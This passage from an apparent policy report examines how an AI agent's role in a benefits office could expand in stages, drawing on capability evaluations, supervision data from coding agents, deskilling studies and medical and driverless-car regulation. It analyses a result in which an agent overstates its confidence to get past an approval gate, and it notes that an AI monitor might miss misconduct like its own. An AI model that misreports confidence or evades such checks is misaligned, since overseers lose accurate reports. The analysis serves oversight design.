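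Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Long tasks are part of the difficulty, because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of the resulting uncertainty. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval spans about 13 months of progress.

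METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI systems might automate research and development, show how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models was very low, because evidence available by then indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such work in key domains. It considered Anthropic's evidence from February inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no.

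By July, Anthropic had more capable models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An approval that depends on inability should therefore have an expiry date, even if the supplier never replaces the model.

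### When the system supplies the evidence

After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years to read them all, so using an AI model made sense. But a model prone to some kind of misconduct might also tend to overlook it.

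Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a simpler case. An agent reports how confident it is in an action, and a gate uses the report to decide whether the agent may act without human approval. They define three quantities, each averaged over the situations the agent meets:

- Helpfulness is H = E[R(s, a)], where R is the value of action a in situation s. It is highest when the agent always selects the most valuable action.
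- Calibration is C = E[S(r, p)], where r is the reported confidence, p is the true chance of success and S is a score that is highest only when r = p. With the Brier score, the part that depends on the report is −(r − p)².
- Autonomy is A = E[q(r)], where q(r) is the chance that the gate approves an action reported with confidence r.

No agent can be maximally helpful, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous if the best action sometimes has a chance of success below the gate's threshold. In those situations, a maximally helpful agent selects the best action and a perfectly calibrated one reports its true chance of success, so a simple pass-or-fail gate blocks the action and the agent is not fully autonomous. With such a gate, the agent can achieve any two of the three, provided that a safe enough alternative action always exists.

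| What the agent gives up | How it handles a doubtful claim |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Chooses the best decision, reports its doubt and waits for a caseworker |
| Calibration | Chooses the best decision, overstates its confidence and acts alone |
| Helpfulness | Chooses a safer but less useful action, reports honestly and acts alone |

The theorem is not very surprising, since the purpose of a gate is to block doubtful actions. The result about incentives is more useful. Suppose training rewards the agent according to

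w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R,

where w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. With a threshold of r_min, overstating confidence pays whenever

w_A × R > w_C × (r_min − p)².

If the threshold is 95 per cent, the true chance is 85 per cent, and R and w_C are both 1, the right-hand side is 0.01. Any weight on autonomy above 0.01 then makes reporting 95 per cent worthwhile.

The office can set the threshold high enough to allow for this. If it wants to let through only claims with a true chance of at least 85 per cent, and w_A is 0.01, it should require a reported confidence of 85 per cent plus √0.01, which is 95 per cent. The agent will exaggerate when the true chance is between 85 and 95 per cent, but below 85 per cent the penalty for exaggerating is too large. The right claims get through, even though many of the reports are false. But if the office needs a true chance of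 at least 95 per cent, the same formula gives a threshold of 105 per cent. Reported confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so no threshold works.

Checking reports against results will eventually expose exaggeration. Under Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 checked outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. Detecting an overstatement of one point could take about 60,000 checked outcomes.

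A common form of audit compares an agent's stated confidence with its overall accuracy, which can fail to show that accuracy will fall when more of the claims are hard. Suppose 90 per cent of claims are easy, with a 99 per cent chance of a correct decision, and the rest are hard, with a 69 per cent chance. An agent that reports 96 per cent confidence for every claim will always pass a gate that requires 95 per cent, and auditors will find that 96 per cent of its decisions were correct. If half the claims at the next stage are hard, only 84 per cent of its decisions will be correct.

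Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions in 540 experimental configurations, in which a model produced several answers and a scoring rule picked the best. All five predictions held, and results were similar with two other families of openly available models. Picking among answers is simpler than training an agent, so the size of the effect in deployed systems remains uncertain. The incentive disappears if nothing rewards the agent for acting alone, but a supplier that trains an agent to complete as many claims as possible may unintentionally create such a reward.

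Lovén and colleagues offer two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. Under commitment, the office decides in advance which situations the agent may handle and sends all other claims to a trusted delegate, such as a senior caseworker. It also sends the delegate any claim on which the agent's honest confidence is below the threshold. This preserves helpfulness and calibration if the delegate always chooses the best action and something outside the agent enforces honest reporting. They assume that this enforcement exists, which is a large assumption when dishonest reporting is the problem. Commitment is more convincing when the limits depend on facts that the office can check itself, such as the size of a payment.

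The other option is to train a separate critic model to estimate the chance of success, rewarding it only for accuracy. Exaggeration would not increase the critic's reward, so nobody has to enforce its honesty. But it needs as much information about each claim as the agent has, and small errors in its estimates will let some doubtful claims through. A critic built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same problems. The basic version has no process for handling the claims that the critic blocks, so the office would still need caseworkers for them.

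### Trying out the next stage

Shadow mode shows how the agent would decide without correction. Suppose the agent and the caseworkers disagree on 300 of 10,000 large claims, and a senior panel sides with the caseworkers on 180 and with the agent on 120. The agent then made 60 more errors than the caseworkers, and the office can see which kinds of claim the errors involved. This comparison misses claims that both got wrong. Shadow mode also cannot show how people would react to the agent, because if it decides to ask a claimant for a missing document, the request is never sent.

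The office can replay past cases to test the agent on any rare or difficult claim in its archive. But a file contains only the answers to questions that caseworkers asked. If the agent would have asked the landlord something else, the office cannot know what the landlord would have replied. The office should use claims that closed after the supplier trained the model, because the training data may include the outcomes of earlier claims.

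Outside testing is most useful when all the other evidence comes from the system or its supplier, but outside testers often depend on the supplier too. For a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

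METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, out of a reasonable concern that publishing it would help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they cannot see.

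A small, reversible trial is the only one of these remedies that gives the agent some of its new authority. The office could choose 1 per cent of large claims at random, let the agent decide them alone, and have caseworkers decide each one again within a week. Random selection prevents managers who want the trial to succeed from choosing easy claims. Because the claims and their consequences are real, the trial is less likely than a planted test to prompt special behaviour. It may still miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as organised fraud or a surge in appeals.

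A trial can have effects that can't be reversed. The UK institute's exercise affected outsiders because the model could reach the internet, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Before its own trial, the benefits office should check that it can correct a wrongful refusal before the claimant's rent is due.

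## How do roles grow without a decision, and can they be taken back?

Gates and trials apply only when someone proposes a promotion, but a role can also grow because people get used to the system. At stage 2 of the benefits office's plan, caseworkers must approve every small claim. If they gradually stop reading the files, the agent is in effect deciding those claims alone, and no gate applies because no manager has granted it more authority.

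### What users of coding agents do

The most detailed evidence of this comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent.

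Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment.

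The agent also worked alone for longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users grew. The rise was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, roles could keep growing for some time without any new model.

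People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among developers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

Newer figures suggest that many approvals mean little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But in a controlled study, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and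 about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Even so, the office should worry about the decline within sessions, because its caseworkers also approve one routine decision after another.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that the checker missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

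In August, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The supplier made this decision, and customers who had never chosen a setting received a notice and then had an agent that asked for approval less often.

Many users had already gone further on their own. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request for approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Each rule saves the user from clicking to approve commands, and few users would think of writing one as giving the AI a larger role.

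All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions flagged for safety review, serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 2.4 per cent of those using the automated checker and 6.3 per cent of those using manual approval. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. The tester study supports dropping that requirement. Monitoring and intervention suit software better than benefits, because programmers can run code to see whether it works and undo many mistakes, whereas checking a refused rent claim takes nearly as much expertise as deciding it. The benefits office could keep its approval step but limit how many approvals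 a caseworker handles in a day, and treat a sharp fall in the time spent on each as a change in the AI's stage of autonomy.

### Do people lose the skill as well?

Lost skill is harder to recover than lost attention, because a caseworker who has forgotten how to assess a claim can't simply start again the next day. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

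Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was active only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

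The doctors might have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance.

The fall in detection rates may have other explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, which could partly reflect chance, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary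 ones.

In a letter responding to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that skills were changing but argued that this was not a reason to retreat from AI. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and may put the effort into something else. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

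*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a larger study from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

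| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

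This is encouraging, but it does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The people in both studies had also learned the job without AI. A caseworker who joins the benefits office at stage 3 has no old skill to recover and may never learn to decide a claim unaided.

The office should record its caseworkers' error rate before stage 2 begins, so that it can compare the agent with staff who do not yet rely on it. In the later period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. The rate before the clinics had AI was 28.4 per cent, although the difference between that and the later rate with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the office measures its caseworkers only after they have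 come to rely on the agent, it could make the agent look better than it is.

### Many small handovers

AI's role can grow this way across a society as well as in one office. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, make decisions and carry them out. As AI gets better at these tasks, each organisation has good reason to use it, and one that refuses may lose out to competitors. Each task handed to AI makes these institutions depend a little less on people, which reduces people's influence over them.

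In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises where this leads. People lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI produces more and more of the culture they consume, and the state becomes effective but no longer needs democratic participation. Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. For example, people with little economic weight find it harder to resist political changes that reduce it further.

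In the benefits office, this could happen without anyone acting unreasonably. One district that hands its small claims to the agent gets shorter queues and loses little. If every district does the same, there may be no caseworkers left to notice that a new rule is causing evictions, or to refuse to apply it.

Tom Davidson objects in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income even if nobody earned a wage, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. He thinks a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power, which is a bad outcome but a different one. If developers had solved misalignment, those few would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times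 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Today, someone who loses their savings can still work, but in an economy that doesn't need workers they would have no wages to fall back on. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, yet the king has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Critics answer that English kings noticed they were losing power, since one was executed and another deposed. The history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weak evidence that the power can be lost unnoticed.

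Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and past technologies changed course as a result. In the office's case, tenants' groups could sue and caseworkers could strike. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends. But some kinds of resistance weaken as the handover proceeds. A strike by caseworkers, for example, has little effect once the agent does their work.

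Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. Their success depends on whether they can still take the work back from AI systems.

### What it takes to reverse an expansion

Whether the benefits office can take back the agent's role depends partly on how many caseworkers it has. Suppose the agent decides 500 claims a day at stage 3. If the office returns it to stage 2, a caseworker with six working hours can approve 36 decisions a day at ten minutes each, so the office needs 14 caseworkers on duty. If it has to switch the agent off, each claim takes perhaps 30 minutes to decide from scratch, and the office needs 42.

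An office that has kept only 14 caseworkers is therefore ready for a demotion but not for a withdrawal. After a withdrawal, those 14 could decide 168 claims a day, leaving 332 undecided. Software can demote an agent automatically, but the office would still have to hire and train people to do the agent's work. If that takes 90 days, almost 30,000 families will be waiting by the end. Even with 60 caseworkers after that, clearing the backlog would take another four and a half months.

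Those people also need to stay good at it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well staff perform with and without it. The office could give caseworkers a random 5 per cent of claims to decide unaided. These 25 claims a day would take about two caseworkers' time and would also provide a running comparison with the agent. Practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the later examinations unaided, and their detection rate still fell. The audits would reveal such a fall.

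Skilled caseworkers can do little unless they also have software that lets them open and decide a claim without the agent, current guidance on the rules, and case notes that a person can follow. An office can lose all of these without noticing. For instance, it might let the licence for its old case-management system lapse.

The supplier contract should also let the office export its records in a usable form, keep the current model running during a transition, and reduce its use of the agent without paying for claims the agent no longer handles. It should require the office's consent before the supplier changes any default that affects how often the agent asks for approval, because an update could otherwise move the agent from stage 2 to stage 3 overnight.

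The only convincing test of all this is to switch the agent off. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that if a cyber-attack suddenly made AI unavailable, health workers used to it might perform worse than they did before they had it. A district could rehearse this for a week each year, on a date the auditors choose, and measure the delays and errors. It should give urgent claims priority so that the exercise doesn't leave anyone without money for rent. Even a successful week would not show what would happen if every district lost the agent at once and tried to hire from the same pool of temporary staff.

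The budget may be the hardest thing to restore. Suppose the agent lets the office cut its staff from 42 to 14, and the government spends the savings on something else. The office might know how to return the work to people but be unable to afford to hire them. Keeping some of the saved salaries in reserve would help, but it would also reduce the savings that justified expanding the agent's role.

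No office can keep every expansion fully reversible, but it can make the time needed to go back a criterion at each gate. Before moving to stage 3, the office might have to show in a rehearsal that it could restore normal service within 30 days. If it can't, it should treat the step as irreversible and ask for much stronger evidence before taking it.

### Should some limits be permanent?

Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should never build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. In their analysis, the risks to people increase as people give up more control to an agent. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

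The benefits agent at stage 3 decides claims alone, but it is not fully autonomous under this definition because the office has set limits on what it can decide. It comes closer at stage 4, where it sets the rules for its own audits.

The tester study is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' argument. An automated checker did far better than people, but that checker is a constraint the agent does not control. The result is evidence against relying on a tired person to approve each action, and it does not support letting an agent rewrite its own limits.

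Davidson, by contrast, thinks that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Mitchell and colleagues' position is easier to defend while nobody can reliably tell whether a system is aligned. If people wrongly judged an agent to be aligned and it could remove its constraints, it might also remove their means of correcting the mistake.

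Anthropic takes a more flexible position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. The company expects AI systems to be allowed a wider range of independent actions as trust in them grows, but it treats giving them irrevocable power as a further step that calls for much more caution. The constitution also asks Claude to give high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including decisions to shut it down or retrain it.

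Mitchell and colleagues would limit what developers build, whereas the constitution focuses mainly on whether people can take power back. Unlike a ban, the constitution's approach allows an agent to earn a larger role. But it has a serious weakness, which is that power can become irrevocable without anyone ever having to decide whether it should. The benefits office, for example, could lose the staff it would need to switch off its agent, yet keep the legal right to do so for years.

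The constitution is also a weak form of precommitment. Anthropic wrote it, can revise it, and earns money when customers give Claude more to do. Anthropic uses it in training but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

The benefits office could combine the two approaches. It could permanently forbid the agent to change its own permissions or audit rules, because the office has little to gain from allowing such changes and could lose its means of detecting mistakes. Within that limit, the agent's role could grow as it builds a good record, as long as the office keeps passing its withdrawal rehearsals. If the office failed a rehearsal, it would have to rebuild its staff or reduce the agent's role, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

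## What do medical software and driverless cars show about approval in stages?

Two American regulators already run schemes like the ones the benefits office might adopt. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. The device's purpose must stay the same, but its software can change within agreed limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for driverless cars, which a company has to earn in order. The DMV sets where and how a car may drive and leaves the software largely to the company.

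### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The FDA normally judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A maker that later needs to change the device generally has to file again. This works better for an artificial hip than for software that its maker could improve every few months by training it on new scans.

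In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), it differed little from the draft, except that it covers AI in general and not only machine learning.

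A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as accepting images from a new brand of scanner.
- The modification protocol gives the method for each change: where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain and test the software, what result counts as a pass, and how the update will reach users.
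- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks, including those of several changes together.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans for a radiologist to check. Its plan might let it release an update that supports a new brand of scanner if the updated software finds at least 90 per cent of the known tumours in 500 scans from that brand. If the software finds only 88 per cent, the company has to keep the old version or go back to the FDA. It can't lower the pass mark on its own, because the mark is part of what the FDA authorised. This is precommitment in the full sense, because the company sets the mark before it knows the result and needs the FDA's consent to change it.

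In an early example that predates the law, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020. The software coaches people without ultrasound training to take pictures of the heart. In the main study, eight nurses scanned 240 patients, and a panel of cardiologists judged almost 99 per cent of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's 2021 action plan on medical AI highlighted the device because its maker had included a plan for future modifications. Under such a plan, the maker could improve the coaching but could not turn the product into one that diagnoses heart failure.

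Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, and that 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan. They called this a possible missed opportunity and wrote that the barriers had not been identified. One likely barrier is that a company has to know, when it first applies, what it will want to change and how it will test the result. Companies that can't predict this lose little by waiting and filing again when they have a change to make.

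Outsiders often can't see everything a company has promised. Only 72 per cent of the plans reported all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for, which were the three parts above and a plan for telling users. Of the plans for telling users, 70 per cent relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 33 per cent put a notice in the software itself. A radiologist who has learned how the old version behaves could easily miss a revised leaflet. The benefits office would face the same problem with caseworkers who know which letters their agent tends to misread.

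### What a plan cannot cover

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, recommends specific changes that the maker can test. Better accuracy, new types of input and a limited extension to another group of patients can qualify. The device generally has to keep its intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorised it.

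The intended use therefore limits which changes such a plan can cover. If the lung software became so accurate that the company wanted it to clear healthy scans without a radiologist looking at them, that would be a different use, and the company would need to apply again, however many updates had passed their tests. In the benefits office, a plan of this kind could cover retraining the agent on a new style of landlord's letter, but not moving it from stage 2 to stage 3.

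So the FDA's experience supports fixing the tests for a system's updates in advance, but offers almost no evidence about fixing the tests for its promotions. The evidence on updates is also thin. Dabek and colleagues counted plans and examined their contents, which does not show whether patients did better or worse with devices that had plans.

A plan also suits small changes better than large ones. A supplier can describe how it will retrain an existing model, but it can hardly describe a successor it has not yet built, which may read letters differently, use new tools and fail in ways the old tests did not cover. General AI models improve mostly by replacement, so this seriously limits where such plans can be used.

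With some software, the question does not arise because a person makes the decision. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the FDA as relaxing its oversight of tools whose output clinicians can independently review. That is sensible if clinicians do review it. Anthropic's study of paid testers is a reason for the regulator to check that they do, for instance by planting errors in the output.

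### Europe's version of the same idea

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

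The benefits agent would be covered, because the Act lists AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. For that category, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Unlike in the FDA's process, no outside body reads the list of planned changes before the system goes into use. A provider could describe its future changes very broadly and later treat almost any update as planned. Authorities can investigate afterwards and order corrections, but by then the update will already have affected claimants. AI in medical devices usually faces a stricter check, because European device law already requires an independent body to assess most of these devices.

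The Act as adopted applied these rules to listed uses, such as benefits, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 43(4) is too new to have a track record.

### Three permits for a driverless car

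California has a longer history of expanding a machine's role in stages. It has allowed tests of autonomous cars with a driver since 2014. Rules that took effect in 2018 added driverless testing and public use (CalChamber Alert, *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*). The DMV proposed a thorough revision of the rules in April 2025, amended it twice after public comment, and adopted it on 28 April 2026.

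The table gives the main conditions for ordinary cars, from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Permit | Who watches the car | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, ready to take over immediately | Trials under controlled conditions, $5 million of financial cover, a description of its safety case |
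| Driverless testing | Staff who monitor the car remotely | 50,000 miles with a driver, a year's data on failures, crashes and hard braking, a plan for police and fire crews |
| Deployment | Staff who monitor the car remotely | 50,000 more miles without a driver, fresh data and a description of the safety case |

During testing, members of the public may ride but the company may not charge them. According to Inside Global Tech, a company that deploys a paid robotaxi service also has to satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, so the service needs approval from two agencies.

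The car may use any public road in California while a test driver is aboard, but once the driver leaves, it must stay within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designed it. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) draws this contrast. The benefits office could copy this approach by letting the agent draft decisions on every kind of claim but decide only a few kinds alone.

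### What 50,000 miles can establish

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, and that hundreds of millions are needed according to statistical research. RAND's figures, described earlier, imply that human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A car that killed people 100 times as often as human drivers do would have about a 95 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

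Heavy trucks, which the 2026 rules admit for the first time, need 500,000 miles at each step, of which up to 400,000 can be in other states. Trucks that crashed at ten times the human rate would have less than one chance in 10,000 of covering the full distance without a crash. The longer distance is a real test for ordinary crashes, but it still provides very little evidence about deaths.

California's rules set no maximum number of crashes during the required miles, so a company with several could in principle qualify. The mileage requirement ensures that a company has some experience to report and exposes a car that fails every few hundred miles, but it proves little else. The DMV must also be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the regulations leave undefined and that is broad enough to fit almost any decision.

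The safety case is supposed to fill the gap between them. A company has to describe its argument that the car is safe, with evidence on matters such as cybersecurity and the AI itself, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. But the company submits a description and keeps most of the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous to submit. The DMV also kept what it calls the self-certification model, under which companies certify their own compliance with many of the requirements.

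This is weaker in practice than on paper, but still stronger than what most AI agents face. A company has to put its reasoning in writing before the DMV lets its cars run without a driver, and the DMV can hold the company to that reasoning after a crash.

### Counting the right failures

Until the revision, companies had to report every disengagement, meaning any time the automated driving mode was switched off. A careful test driver taking over before a crowded junction counted the same as a dangerous malfunction. A company could therefore improve its figures by telling drivers to step in less often, which might make the tests more dangerous. The correction rates that some schemes use to decide when to promote AI agents have a similar flaw.

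The DMV concluded that the count gave no meaningful insight into safety and dropped it. Companies now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. They must report these takeovers every month, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. They also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and have to be retrieved.

The new measure is closer to what matters, but it depends on someone judging whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or merely cautious, and the company's own employee makes that judgment first. The old count was crude but hard to dispute. The benefits office would face the same tradeoff if it counted only its caseworkers' serious corrections instead of all of them. A sensible compromise would be to record every correction and have auditors classify a sample.

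The companies had asked for this change, and for others. The DMV also withdrew a proposal requiring companies to report material changes to their safety cases within ten business days, after they objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. The people who bear the risk when a system is promoted seldom negotiate the terms. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, complained that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and removed a requirement that would have let fire crews see from outside whether a car was driving itself. It described firefighters who reached an overturned vehicle and found several driverless cars stopped close by.

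### What a company may change without asking

A company that holds a driverless permit has to apply again before it changes the car's level of automation, types of road, or days or hours of operation, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, expands into new areas, removes a restriction, or adds a new make or model. Each application requires another 25,000 test miles for an ordinary car or 250,000 for a heavy truck, and a company still at the driverless testing stage has to cover them with a driver in the seat. In effect, a company that expands into a new area goes back a stage there and keeps its authority everywhere else.

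SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, objected that changes that seem arbitrary, such as different operating hours or a few added local roads, could trigger the 250,000-mile requirement. The objection is reasonable for small changes, since a truck that already drives until ten at night probably doesn't need 250,000 miles to show that it can drive until eleven. The DMV kept hours, areas and models on the list, choosing a rule that is easy to apply over one that fits every case.

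Software is missing from that list. A company has to give the version number when it applies for a testing permit, but the DMV accepts that versions change regularly and treats the number as a marker in time. The deployment rules also require companies to promise updates that improve safety. A company could therefore replace much of its driving software at once and keep its permit, as long as it added no undisclosed self-driving functions. This is sensible, because otherwise cars with a known braking fault could stay on the road while the company drove another 25,000 miles. But after such a replacement, much of the record that earned the permit comes from software that no longer drives the cars.

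The deployment rules also don't require a set mileage before a company expands its fleet, for example from 100 cars to 1,000, although a larger fleet will have more crashes at the same crash rate.

| | FDA change plan | EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | California driverless permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The device's intended use | The system's purpose and compliance | Roads, areas, hours, speed, vehicle model |
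| What can change without a new approval | Updates in the authorised plan | Changes the provider determined in advance | Most software updates, number of cars in service |
| Who sees the plan or evidence first | The FDA | The provider itself, or an independent body for some products | The DMV, largely in the form of descriptions and certificates |

The benefits office needs both kinds of limit. If it copied only California's approach, its supplier could replace the model at will. The FDA's approach would add tests for each new model, but it includes no procedure for giving the agent more authority.

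### How Cruise lost its permits

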